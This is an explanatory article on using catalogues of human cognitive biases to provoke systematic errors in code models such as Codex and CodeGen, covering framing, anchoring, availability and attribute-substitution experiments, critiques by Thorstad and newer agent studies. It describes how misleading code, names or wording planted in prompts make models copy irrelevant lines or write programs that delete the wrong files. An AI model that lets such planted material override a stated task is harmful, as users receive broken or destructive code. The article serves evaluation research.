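# Using lists of human cognitive biases to find systematic failures in language and code models

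## What a cognitive bias is and how a list of them becomes a test plan

A cognitive bias is a systematic deviation from rational judgment. Many people make the same mistake in the same direction, under conditions that an experimenter can set up in advance. Psychologists have catalogued these biases since the early 1970s. Since 2022, computer scientists have used the catalogue to look for faults in language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text how to continue a piece of writing) and in code models, which do the same for computer programs. They treat a known human bias as a mistake that a model might also make, and use the psychologists' experiment as a guide to provoking it.

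In discussions of AI the word "bias" more often means unfairness to a social group. A cognitive bias need not favour or harm anyone.

### Errors as evidence

The catalogue grew out of the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a small number of heuristics, mental shortcuts that turn a hard judgment into a simpler one. Heuristics usually work, but they can cause errors. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of judging an object's distance partly by how sharply we see it. This is sensible because distant objects look less sharp, but in poor visibility it makes things seem farther away than they are.

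This link between a shortcut and its characteristic error gave psychologists a way to study thinking, which they cannot observe directly. A wrong answer can reveal more about how a person reached it than a correct one, which could come from careful calculation, a good shortcut or a lucky guess. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad reconstructs the reasoning: each proposed heuristic predicts a specific and unexpected departure from the accepted rules of rationality, so finding that departure in the laboratory counts as evidence for the heuristic. The subtitle of the 1974 article makes the same point: "Biases in judgments reveal some heuristics of thinking under uncertainty."

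One experiment in that article illustrates this inference. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. If people in a hurry multiply the first few numbers and then adjust upwards too little, both groups should guess too low, and the group that starts with the large numbers should guess higher than the other. The median guesses were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one; the true answer is 40,320. Poor arithmetic alone would explain the low guesses but not why the order mattered.

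By 1983 more than 420 publications had cited the article, according to a note printed with Tversky and Kahneman's commentary in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1983). Thorstad observes that as the field grew, researchers began to study biases separately from the heuristics that the biases had first been used to reveal. That separation makes it possible to list biases without the heuristics behind them, and makes the list useful to someone who has no theory of how a model works.

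### Four biases in people

The study that set out the method for code models drew on four biases: framing, anchoring, availability and attribute substitution.

A framing effect is a change in answer caused by wording or presenting the same problem differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 students read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read that under programme C 400 people would die, while programme D had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C. Programmes A and C are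 the same, because 400 of the 600 people die if 200 are saved, and B and D are also the same. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

Anchoring is the pull of a person's answer towards a value they saw beforehand. In the 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who got 10 and 45% among those who got 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Because the subjects saw the number come from a wheel, they had no reason to treat it as a hint about the answer.

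Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether each of five letters, K, L, N, R and V, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Words that start with "k" are far easier to think of than words with "k" in third place, and 105 of the 152 people favoured first place for most of the letters. The median estimate was that first place was twice as common. All five letters are in fact more common in third place, and a typical text has about twice as many words with "k" in third place as words that start with it.

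Attribute substitution, a later addition to the catalogue, means answering an easier related question in place of the one asked. The usual illustration is a professor who, when asked how likely a job candidate is to get tenure one day, reports how impressive the candidate's job talk was. That example isn't based on data, but an older experiment in the 1974 article fits the definition. Subjects read short sketches of people and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some had been told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others the reverse, but their judgments were essentially the same. Apparently the subjects judged how much each sketch resembled an engineer, which is easier, and ignored the proportions. When a sketch contained no useful information, they put the probability at one half in both conditions. When they had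 no sketch, they used the proportions correctly.

These experiments differ in whether they need a correct answer, and so do the tests on models. Showing that people misjudge the letter "k" required counting words. The disease problem has no correct answer, because a person may reasonably prefer the sure programme or the gamble, so the fault appears only when responses to the two versions of the question are compared.

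### From a bias to a test

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, used known human errors to predict errors nobody had yet looked for, mainly in Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs from English descriptions. Tversky and Kahneman had reasoned in the opposite direction, using errors to discover mental shortcuts. Jones and Steinhardt did not need access to the model's training data or internal workings, just as the psychologists had not needed access to the brain.

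Jones and Steinhardt's method has three steps, the first of which is to translate a human bias into the new setting. A bias about epidemics or letters of the alphabet does not apply literally to a program that writes code, so the researcher states the core of the bias in general terms and asks what that fault would look like in such a program. Jones and Steinhardt took the core of the framing effect to be reliance on irrelevant information. A code model with the same weakness might build its answer out of unrelated code in the prompt. To test this, they placed an irrelevant function before an ordinary programming problem and ended the function with a line such as `pass`, an instruction to do nothing. This produces paired prompts, which are two versions of one task that differ only in a bias cue. The cue is the added wording, number or code that should trigger the error while leaving the task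 largely unchanged.

The next step is to measure how much the cue harms the model's output. For code, the natural measure is functional accuracy, the share of generated programs that pass all the test cases for their problem. A drop in accuracy shows that the cue matters but not why, since a longer and odder prompt could cause errors in many ways.

So the researchers finally search the output for a failure marker, a feature showing that the predicted error occurred and not some other one. In the framing test the marker is the planted line itself, copied word for word into the solution. They also count how often the line turns up when nobody has planted it, because some ordinary output contains `pass` anyway. Jones and Steinhardt made four such translations:

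| Human bias | Change to the prompt | Failure marker |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | An irrelevant function, ending in a chosen line, precedes the task | The chosen line appears in the solution |
| Anchoring | A similar but wrong solution precedes the task | Parts of the wrong solution appear in the new one |
| Availability | The task asks for two operations in the less usual order, such as adding and then squaring | The program does them in the usual order |
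| Attribute substitution | The task asks for a function name that contradicts the description | The program does what the name suggests |

Accuracy alone is not enough, for two reasons. First, an accuracy score counts code that fails to run and code that deletes every file in a user's home directory as one failure each, though the second does far more harm. Second, repeated mistakes are harder to spot in open-ended output. A model that sorts pictures into ten categories can make only a limited number of different mistakes, and a table of right and wrong labels lists them all. A code model can write the same mistake in countless ways, so any particular wrong program may appear only once, and counting identical outputs would miss the pattern. Researchers can use the marker to group those varied outputs into one kind of error and count them. Code is also convenient to study because test cases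 can settle whether a program is correct.

In the experiments that followed, Codex lost accuracy and produced the predicted markers. These results confirm the predicted fault, but they don't show that models and people arrive at it in the same way. Some tests also match the human bias more loosely than others. In people, availability bias affects judgments of how frequent something is. The availability test in the table involves no such judgment and checks only whether a model falls back on the program that is probably more common in its training data. The link is an analogy, and the human bias serves only to suggest where to look for failures.

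*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 150 cognitive heuristics in the literature. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a survey by Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), lists nearly forty biases that researchers had already examined in language models.

### Scores that need no answer key

Many questions people ask models are more like the disease problem than a programming exercise, because no test case can settle them. Two later measures compare a model with itself, so they suit such questions.

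The flip rate is the share of paired prompts on which the model's decision changes when the bias cue is added. If a model answers 50 pairs and changes its decision on 6, its flip rate is 12%. On the disease problem, a model that picks the sure programme under both wordings has not flipped, and neither has one that picks the gamble both times. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure "bias sensitivity" and notes that it does not depend on whether either decision is correct. A model that chose between two options at random would flip on about half of all pairs even if the cue had no effect, so it helps to repeat the prompts. Sovrano and colleagues kept only pairs on which repeated runs of a model agreed at least 80% of the time.

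A flip rate also treats all changes alike, whichever way they go. The signed bias score, which Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, applies to answers on a numbered scale, records both size and direction:

s = k × (mean answer with the cue − mean answer without it) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options on the scale. The largest possible shift is n − 1, so the score stays between −1 and +1. The factor k is +1 if the human bias predicts a move up the scale and −1 if it predicts a move down. If a model's average choice on an 11-point scale is 4.0 without the cue and 6.0 with it, and people would also move up, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. The same shift on a 7-point scale would give 0.33. If people would move down instead, k is −1 and the first score becomes −0.2, because the model moved against the human pattern.

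A model with signed scores of 0.2 on one item and −0.2 on another averages zero, the same as a model that ignores the cue. Kraishan therefore also reports the absolute value of the score.

### Two meanings of "bias"

These measures reflect two meanings of "bias" that appear throughout the literature. Jones and Steinhardt define a bias as a breach of a norm of rationality, as does Thorstad. The other meaning is sensitivity to something that should not matter. Kraishan explicitly adopts this second meaning and says that the score measures susceptibility to the cue, not the quality of either answer. Papers often combine the two. Sumita and colleagues define cognitive bias as deviation "from norm or rationality", but score a model by its inconsistency. In their test for order bias, for example, a model compares two texts twice with the order swapped, and the score is the share of cases in which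 it prefers the text in the same position both times.

The difference hardly matters for the disease problem, because rationality itself requires treating identical options identically, but it can matter a good deal elsewhere. Suppose a prompt mentions a number before asking for an estimate, with no wheel of fortune to show that the number is random. A model that moves towards the number is sensitive to it, but a sensible reader might move too, assuming that people seldom mention numbers for no reason. The shift is irrational only if the number carries no information. That depends on the cue the experimenter chose, so the score cannot establish it.

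Many philosophers doubt that norms of rationality apply to language models, because models may lack consciousness, unified agency or any real understanding of norms. Thorstad avoids this problem with what he calls a surrogate account, which counts a model's output as a cognitive bias if it would be one in a person. For example, someone who reads a list of 19 famous actresses and 20 less famous male actors might then recall more women than men. If that is availability bias in the reader, it is also availability bias in a model that gives the same answer under similar conditions. One could object that models might be subject to quite different norms from people. Thorstad replies that looking for human biases would then be a poor way to study models in the first place.

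Under the surrogate account, every dispute about human rationality extends to models. Thorstad's example is a puzzle with four cards showing an ace, a king, a two and a seven. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. The logically correct choice is the ace and the seven, since only an ace paired with something other than a two can break the rule, but far fewer than one person in ten chooses them. People tend to turn over the ace and the two. Psychologists long treated this as a failure of reasoning, until Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed in 1994 that the ace and the two are the most informative cards for somebody who wants to know whether aces and twos are associated at all, provided that both are fairly rare. If they are right about people, a model that picks the same two cards is not biased either.

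Thorstad does not use this defence in every case. In a 2024 post, also titled *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, he accepts that chat models show real framing effects on problems like the one about the disease, and that these effects are undesirable.

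## Codex and CodeGen with misleading code in the prompt: framing and anchoring

In their first two experiments, Jones and Steinhardt put misleading code before a programming problem. They used an unrelated function to test for framing and a wrong solution to test for anchoring. Accuracy fell in both experiments, often steeply. The anchoring result is harder to interpret, and Thorstad has argued that it is not evidence of bias.

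### The models and the problems

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made Codex by further training language models from the GPT-3 family on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Their largest model had 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Jones and Steinhardt used a version named "davinci-001" through OpenAI's developer interface. OpenAI had not published that version's design, and Jones and Steinhardt assumed that it resembled the 12-billion-parameter model.

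The other model, CodeGen, came from the software company Salesforce. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) released it because no open model could compete with Codex at the time. They trained it first on mostly English text, then on code in six programming languages, and finally on Python alone. Jones and Steinhardt report 6.2 billion parameters for their copy, while Nijkamp and colleagues report 6.1 billion.

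Codex and CodeGen continued a program from the beginning that a user supplied, rather than replying to messages like a chat assistant. They wrote one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Jones and Steinhardt had both models pick the most probable token at every step, so chance played no part.

The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published exercises. Each exercise starts with a signature, the line that names a function and its inputs. A docstring follows, which describes in English what the function should do and usually gives a few examples of inputs and correct results. The model writes the rest of the function, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem check it. HumanEval also includes a correct solution to every problem, which the anchoring test needed.

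Without misleading code in the prompt, Codex solved 54 of the 164 problems (32.9%) and CodeGen solved 42 (25.6%).

### An irrelevant function before the problem

For the framing test, Jones and Steinhardt picked another HumanEval problem at random, copied its signature and docstring, and wrote a single line where the solution should go. They placed this function above the real problem. In one illustration, the real problem asks for a function `concatenate` that joins strings. The function above it, `sum`, is documented as adding two numbers but only prints "Hello world". Codex's whole answer to `concatenate` was the same print statement, though it solved the problem without the extra function.

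They tried five such lines. Two of them, `pass` and `raise NotImplementedError`, are standard placeholders for unwritten code. `assert False` stops the program with an error, `return False` returns false for every input, and the last line prints a greeting. The table gives the percentage functional accuracy with the extra function in place and the percentage of outputs that contain the planted line. The figures in brackets are the percentage of outputs that contain the line when the prompt is ordinary.

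| Planted line | Codex: accuracy | Codex: line appears | CodeGen: accuracy | CodeGen: line appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 2.4 | 91.7 (1.4) | 1.5 | 79.3 (0.0) |
| `pass` | 3.0 | 92.7 (9.7) | 2.1 | 78.7 (0.0) |
| `assert False` | 3.3 | 92.7 (0.0) | 4.2 | 72.6 (0.1) |
| `return False` | 4.9 | 65.6 (11.5) | 3.6 | 64.6 (0.0) |
| `print("Hello world!")` | 10.6 | 62.2 (0.0) | 11.0 | 58.2 (0.0) |

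Codex reproduced the planted line in 81% of its outputs, averaged over the five lines, compared with 4.5% for ordinary prompts. CodeGen reproduced it in 70.7%, compared with almost zero for ordinary prompts. Jones and Steinhardt point out that both models copied `return False` even where the function signature called for a different type of result, such as a number or a list.

Copying could explain nearly all of the drop in accuracy caused by the print statement. Codex left that line out of 37.8% of its programs. If all its correct programs were in that group, 28% of the group passed, which is not far below the usual 32.9%. The same calculation for `return False` gives at most 14%, so either the extra function also lowered Codex's accuracy in some other way, or the problems on which it avoided copying were harder than average.

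Whether the copying is a mistake depends on what the model is for. In a real file, a function that contains only `pass` often has other unwritten functions around it, so a model built to predict the next line might be right to predict `pass` again. Jones and Steinhardt concede this, writing that some of their results, including the copying of `pass`, show how "optimizing likelihood could be at odds with human intent". The table partly fits that explanation, since Codex copied the two placeholders more than 90% of the time and the greeting only 62% of the time. But hardly any programmer fills one function after another with "Hello world!", so a rate as high as 62% suggests that Codex repeated what it had just seen even where a typical file would not.

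### A wrong solution before the problem

Jones and Steinhardt associate framing with irrelevant information and anchoring with partial information. Their use of anchoring differs from the wheel-of-fortune experiment, where the anchor was a random number, but it suits programming, where a file may well contain a partly correct solution.

They built each wrong solution, or anchor function, in the same way. They copied the problem's signature and left out its docstring. Below it they put the first *n* lines of the correct solution, with *n* anywhere from 0 to 8. Then they added two wrong lines. One of their examples is a problem named `common`, which asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. With *n* = 2, the anchor function looks like this:

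```
def common(l1, l2):            # signature, from the problem
    ret = set()                # first correct line
    for e1 in l1:              # second correct line
        for var in [l1, l2]:   # first wrong line
            print(var)         # second wrong line
```

After the anchor function comes the problem itself, docstring and examples included, and then the same two correct lines again. The model has to continue from there. The correct solution would now go through the second list and keep whatever matches. Codex continued differently:

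```
        for var in [l1, l2]:   # same as in the anchor function
            if e1 in var:      # new
                ret.add(e1)    # new
    return sorted(ret)
```

This program keeps every element of the first list because it checks whether each one is in that same list. For the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], an example in the docstring gives the answer [2, 3], but Codex's program returns [2, 3, 5, 8]. Codex built one of the anchor function's wrong lines into an otherwise sensible solution, rather than copying the function or ignoring it.

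Jones and Steinhardt named this kind of anchor "print-var" because it prints the function's inputs. Another kind, "add-var", turns the inputs into text, joins them, stores the result as `tmp` and ends with `return tmp`. The table gives the results for both on Codex. All columns except the first two are percentages, and the last two are for print-var.

| *n* | Problems | Accuracy, no anchor | Accuracy, print-var | Accuracy, add-var | Output has the `for var in` loop | Output is an exact copy |
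|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 32.3 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 127 | 47.2 | 29.9 | 33.1 | 60.6 | 39.4 |
| 2 | 117 | 51.3 | 36.8 | 39.3 | 47.9 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 107 | 57.0 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 43.9 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 99 | 60.6 | 46.5 | 38.4 | 32.3 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 82 | 64.6 | 51.2 | 41.5 | 31.7 | 15.9 |
| 6 | 65 | 66.2 | 46.2 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 16.9 |
| 7 | 55 | 70.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
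| 8 | 47 | 70.2 | 57.4 | 40.4 | 31.9 | 14.9 |

Jones and Steinhardt write that the anchor functions consistently lower accuracy, but for Codex this holds only from *n* = 1 onwards. At *n* = 0 the anchor made almost no difference to Codex, which solved 56 problems with the print-var anchor, 53 with add-var and 54 with neither. CodeGen's accuracy did fall at *n* = 0, from about 25% to 22% with print-var.

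Between the first two rows, the number of Codex outputs containing the planted loop rose from 21 at *n* = 0 to 77 at *n* = 1, even though 37 problems had dropped out of the sample. The end of the prompt also changed. From *n* = 1 onwards, the prompt ends with a line that also appears earlier, in the anchor function, where the wrong lines directly follow it. Codex may have been continuing a repeated passage the way it continued before, which would be a narrower fault than a general pull towards similar solutions. An anchor function that did the same work in different words would help to tell the two apart, but the anchors in this experiment always repeated the correct lines word for word.

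The lower rows deserve less weight. Jones and Steinhardt removed every problem whose whole solution would have appeared in the prompt, so by *n* = 8 only 47 problems with long solutions remained, and each accounted for two percentage points of accuracy. With the print-var anchor, Codex solved 17 fewer problems than without it at *n* = 7 but only 6 fewer at *n* = 8, a change that doesn't support any conclusion. The rise in unaided accuracy down the table doesn't mean that the later problems are easier, since the prompt already contains more of the answer.

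A program can contain the planted loop and still be correct. At *n* = 3, 47 of Codex's programs had the loop, and 12 of those passed every test. The loop therefore shows that the anchor function influenced the output, but not that it made the program wrong. The anchoring results also lack a baseline for how often the loop appears unprompted, which the framing results give for each line, although the low figure at *n* = 0 suggests that Codex rarely writes `for var in` without prompting.

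Exact copies matter because a model that only repeats the anchor function is doing much the same as in the framing test. At *n* = 2, 47.9% of Codex's programs had the loop but only 17.1% were exact copies, so copying falls well short of explaining the result. Copying explains far more of CodeGen's result with the print-var anchor. At *n* = 8, 63.8% of its programs had the loop and 55.3% were exact copies, while accuracy fell from 46.7% to 25.5%. With the add-var anchor, CodeGen more often combined part of the anchor with other code. Depending on *n*, between 13% and 79% of its programs contained `return tmp`, and no more than about 12% were exact copies. However, `return tmp` is weaker evidence of anchoring than the loop, because `tmp` is a common name for a temporary value.

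Another possible explanation for the effect was that the anchor function and the function Codex had to write shared a name, which might have led the model to treat them as two versions of the same function. Jones and Steinhardt repeated the test on Codex with a 1 added to the anchor function's name and a 2 added to the other's. They report that this changed very little. That is true of accuracy, which with print-var differed by at most about six points in any row. But exact copies became more common in every row, rising from 7.3% to 20.6% at *n* = 0 and from 16.9% to 34.4% at *n* = 6. The shared name therefore did not cause the effect, and it may even have reduced copying.

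### Thorstad's objections to the anchoring result

Anchoring can refer to a mental process or to a bias. In the process, a person starts from some value and moves away from it step by step, usually stopping too soon. For example, people asked when George Washington became president may start from 1776 and work upwards. They typically answer about 1786, but the correct year is 1789. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad objects that Jones and Steinhardt sometimes write as if they had found this process in code models, with phrases such as "adjust their output towards related solutions", though they had no evidence about process. He argues that psychologists had likewise inferred the process in people without evidence, and that for two decades, studies tracing people's thinking in the early anchoring experiments found no such adjustment.

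He is right about this, but the objection does little to weaken the experiment, since the method is used to predict faults, not the process behind them. If anything, the sudden change between *n* = 0 and *n* = 1 is a further reason to doubt that any gradual adjustment took place.

Thorstad's next objection is more fundamental. He argues that an informative anchor may rightly influence an answer, as the asking price of a house influences what people will pay. The anchor functions are informative because they resemble correct solutions and even begin with lines from one. To show a bias, Jones and Steinhardt would have to prove that the models relied too much on this information, which Thorstad says they did not try to do.

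The design of the prompt weakens this defence. The signature and the correct lines in the anchor function appear again after the problem, so the anchor function adds only the two wrong lines. The docstring also provides enough information to identify them as wrong, because it specifies what the function must do and includes examples. For `common`, it specifies that the function must return a sorted list, but a function that prints its inputs returns nothing. Lack of ability doesn't fully explain the failures either. At *n* = 1, Codex solved 60 problems without the print-var anchor and 38 with it, so it failed at least 22 problems with the anchor that it had solved without it.

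A year later, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, took correct HumanEval solutions, reversed one operation in the first part (changing a plus to a minus, for example) and had models finish the program. They argued that a good model should treat such a beginning as a hint and at worst discard it, so it should do no worse than with no beginning at all. A CodeGen model with about two billion parameters fell short of this standard, passing 3.1% of the time with a flawed beginning, compared with 9.3% with none and 54.9% with a correct one. Their test was harsher than the anchoring test in one respect, because the flaw was in the program the model had to continue, whereas a model can ignore a separate anchor function. By the same standard, Codex over-used the anchor at every *n* from 1 to 8, but not at *n* = 0.

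Thorstad could answer that this standard is unfair when every hint in the sample is bad. It is sensible to trust a source that is usually right, even though doing so causes harm when the source is wrong. This is close to his last objection, that a model can reasonably treat the code in its prompt as relevant. Codex and CodeGen were trained mostly on code that people wrote in good faith, with few examples meant to trick them. He compares their position to that of his readers, who have no reason to suspect that he has lied about the studies he describes.

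This is partly right, because nearby code usually does help. *PolyCodeEval* (2026) compared functions that models wrote in isolation with functions they wrote as part of a whole file, with related code in view, and the related code raised the pass rate of both models tested. A model that ignored surrounding code would therefore be a worse programmer. But the presumption in favor of nearby code should yield to contrary evidence, and every prompt in the anchoring test provides that evidence by stating the task directly below the anchor function. A model can prefer the stated task to unexplained code that does not perform it without suspecting a trick.

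That leaves the conflict Jones and Steinhardt point out between likely text and the text the user wants. Other experiments show how strongly models can favor likely text. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models, including CodeGen, the code leading up to a line that had once contained a bug in a Java project, and had them write that line. On average, 44.44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the historical ones. The buggy line was not in the prompt, so this was not anchoring. The models had either learned the line in training or were prone to the same mistake as the original programmer.

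Repeating the anchor function may not be an error if the output is judged only as a guess about what comes next in a file. But Thorstad's own test is whether the same output would count as a bias in a person, and a person with this prompt would have a function to write and a description of it. By that standard, the results from *n* = 1 onwards look like over-use of the anchor, even if Jones and Steinhardt did not set out to prove it. Research from 2004 found a similar anchoring effect in human developers who reuse existing work.

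Thorstad's paper does not address the framing test on code, and his arguments have less force there. Jones and Steinhardt chose the preceding function at random, so there is no reason to think it contained useful information about the problem. The only defense left is the presumption of relevance, which would have to justify responding with "Hello world" to a request to join strings.

### Related tests on newer models

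Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either experiment on code models from 2025 or 2026. HumanEval would be a poor basis for one today because, as *Eval Factsheets* (2025) notes, its test cases are public, so newer models may have been trained on them. A model that had memorized the correct solution would resist the anchor even if it were still susceptible to anchoring on unfamiliar problems.

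Several recent studies test related faults. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, understand short programs. Adding useless code, such as branches that never run, lowered the models' accuracy at predicting the output by 6.5 percentage points on average. Misleading comments and misleading print statements each lowered it by about 13 points. These drops are smaller than those in the framing test, though reading a program is a different task from writing one. Shahriar and colleagues tested anchoring in the search for security flaws, using the result of an earlier scan as the anchor.

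*Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) comes closer to the half-right solution. It studies code that worked in one place but contains a bug once moved to another. The paper found that models overlooked such bugs and reproduced them as correct code in nearly 60% of cases. But the task was to reuse the old code, so the user wanted some copying.

The nearest modern counterpart to the anchoring test is *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies coding agents, models that can open files, run commands and edit a whole project. *SWE-Residual* collected 198 pieces of work that an earlier agent had declared finished but that still failed hidden tests. It gave five newer agents the original request with this flawed work already in place, and compared the results with the same agents' attempts at the same tasks from a clean start. These are in effect paired prompts, with a natural mistake as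 the bias cue instead of a planted one.

Every agent did worse on tasks from DeepSWE, a collection of long programming jobs, with success rates falling by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points. Gemini-3.8-Flash dropped from 72.2% to 20.0%, and GPT-6-Sol from 65.6% to 33.5%. When the agents failed, they had kept between 86% and 99% of the lines they inherited, and in most failed runs the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. From a clean start, the same agents passed between 73% and 88% of those tests. Li and colleagues named this pattern "acceptance bias", meaning that the agent judges what is left to do by the existing work instead of the request.

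Thorstad's point about relevance applies more strongly here than to Codex. The inherited work was very good evidence, since the typical DeepSWE example already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, and the agents had no warning that anything was wrong with it. Still, they had the request and could have run their own tests or discarded the inherited work. None discarded it, and they did worse than when they had nothing to build on, which counts as over-use by Dinh and colleagues' standard.

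In 11 of 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, GPT-6-Sol identified the defect in the earlier work and tried to fix it but still failed. Gemini-3.8-Flash, Qwen-3.8-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash each did so in at most 2 of 30.

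## Codex answering a more familiar or an easier question: availability and attribute substitution

Jones and Steinhardt's other experiments on code used prompts without misleading code. They asked Codex for short arithmetic functions, wording each request so that a different, perhaps more tempting function was close to the one they wanted. They then tried the same idea on requests to delete files. These results are only for Codex because CodeGen often wrote nonsense in response to such prompts.

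### Squaring a sum and summing squares

The availability experiment is about the order of two operations. One changes a single number (squaring, cubing, quadrupling or taking the square root), and the other combines two numbers (adding, subtracting or multiplying). A programmer can carry out each of the 12 possible pairs in either order. With inputs of 3 and 4, summing the squares gives 25, while squaring the sum gives 49.

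Jones and Steinhardt reasoned that programmers usually transform individual numbers before combining them, as when they compute distances or variances. They guessed that GitHub therefore holds more programs of that kind, and that Codex would write one even when asked to combine the numbers first. Codex solved 50% of the requests in the usual order and 17% in the reverse order. For example, when asked for a function that squares the sum of its inputs, Codex correctly named it `square_sum` but squared the inputs before adding them. Where reversing the order led to an error, 75% of the outputs were the program for the usual order.

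These percentages come from only 12 pairs, so 50% is six correct answers and 17% is two. A share of exactly 75% is then possible only if reversing the order made four answers wrong and three of those four were the usual program. The order also doesn't matter for every pair. For positive numbers, squaring, cubing or taking square roots before multiplying gives the same result as doing it afterwards, and so does quadrupling two numbers before adding or subtracting them. That leaves seven pairs on which the wrong order could produce a wrong result.

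The guess about GitHub is also doubtful, because Jones and Steinhardt did not count how often each order occurs there. Their examples only partly support it. Distances and variances involve summing squares, but these are squares of differences, so a programmer subtracts before squaring. For subtraction and squaring, the "reverse" order may well be more familiar.

A control experiment dealt with another worry. Files on GitHub seldom contain commands such as "Write a function that...", so the style of the prompt might have caused the errors. Jones and Steinhardt therefore supplied the first line of the function and a description in place of a command:

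```
def square_sum(x, y):
    #function squares the sum of its inputs
```

Accuracy over both orders was 54.1%, up from about a third. Of the errors, 27.2% used the usual order instead of the reverse, and none did the opposite. These figures match 13 correct programs out of 24, with three reversals among the 11 errors. The 27.2% is not directly comparable with the earlier 75%, because it covers all errors, while the 75% covers only errors that appeared when the order changed. Each percentage seems to represent three programs.

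All three reversals in the control went the way Jones and Steinhardt had predicted. If both directions were equally likely, that would happen one time in eight, so the result is only weak evidence. The name `square_sum` is another possible cause, since a reader could easily take it to mean a sum of squares.

### A function name that contradicts the request

Jones and Steinhardt tested the influence of names directly in their attribute substitution experiment. In a typical prompt, they asked Codex for a function named `product_plus_2` that sums its inputs. A function's name doesn't affect what it does, so the correct answer still adds the inputs. Codex used the requested name but wrote the calculation that the name describes.

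Each of the 90 prompts combined a sum, difference or product with a name made from one of those three words and a number, either 0 to 5 or a power of ten up to 10,000. The table gives the results in percent for three positions of the name.

| Position of the name | Correct | Program does what the name describes | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name requested | 100.0 | – | 0.0 |
| Within the English instruction | 4.4 | 80.0 | 15.6 |
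| In a function signature below the instruction | 4.4 | 70.0 | 25.6 |
| In a function signature above a short description | 4.6 | 51.7 | 43.7 |

Codex scored 100% in the top row because Jones and Steinhardt started from plain requests for a sum, a difference and a product that it already solved. The figure therefore doesn't measure its general ability, but it does show that Codex could perform all three operations when nothing interfered. The 4.4% is four prompts out of 90, and even that may overstate how well Codex did when the function's name conflicted with the requested operation. The total is 90 only if every operation is paired with every name, and three of those pairs contain no conflict, such as a sum called `sum_plus_0`.

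The experiment did not include prompts with a neutral name, such as `f`, so we can't tell how many of the "other errors" came from the conflict and how many from the changed layout of the prompt. This matters less for the programs that matched the name, because when a prompt asks for a sum and Codex returns a product plus two, the name is the only plausible source.

In the bottom row, the description comes after the name, directly above where Codex has to write. Codex followed the name much less often there, but it made other mistakes instead, so it was not correct more often.

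The link to the human bias is loose, because people who substitute one question for another choose an easier one, and a product plus two takes more calculation than a sum. Perhaps the name was easier to turn into code, since `product_plus_2` already states the steps. Jones and Steinhardt also concede that programs on GitHub may match their function names more often than their descriptions, in which case Codex was repeating a pattern from its training data.

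### Deleting too many files

Jones and Steinhardt next used attribute substitution to look for errors that do harm and are hard to undo. They asked Codex for programs that delete every file in a folder that imports all the packages on a list. (A package is a bundle of ready-made code that a Python program can load.) One list named four packages: statsmodels, plotly, seaborn and scipy. Codex's program went through the folder correctly, but it decided what to delete with this test:

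```
if re.search("import statsmodels", fp.read()):
```

The other three packages appear nowhere in the test. A file that uses statsmodels and none of the others would be gone.

This was one of two simplifications that Jones and Steinhardt had predicted. A program might check only the first package on the list, or it might delete a file that imports any of them. They considered "any of" easier than "all of" because the program can delete a file as soon as it finds one match.

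They drew ten lists of each length from one to six, using ten common packages, and sorted the resulting programs by hand. With one or two packages, 90% of the programs were correct, but with three or more, at least 80% wrongly deleted files. As the lists grew longer, more of the errors came from checking only the first package.

A change in the prompt's wording may also have caused the sharp change between two packages and three. The prompt said "both" for two packages and "all of" for three or more, so the wording changed where the errors began. Testing a two-package list with "all of" would have separated the two explanations. The wording change can't explain the rise in first-package errors on longer lists, because the wording stayed the same from three packages upwards.

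Jones and Steinhardt also tested a version of the prompt that gave the function name `delete_all_with_libraries` with a description below it. Codex still wrote many programs that deleted files importing any of the packages, but it produced far more harmless failures than with the original prompt, including endless lists of import statements and code that would not run. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that this prompt resembled the training data less than the original did. The rate of destructive programs therefore depends a good deal on how a user lays out the request.

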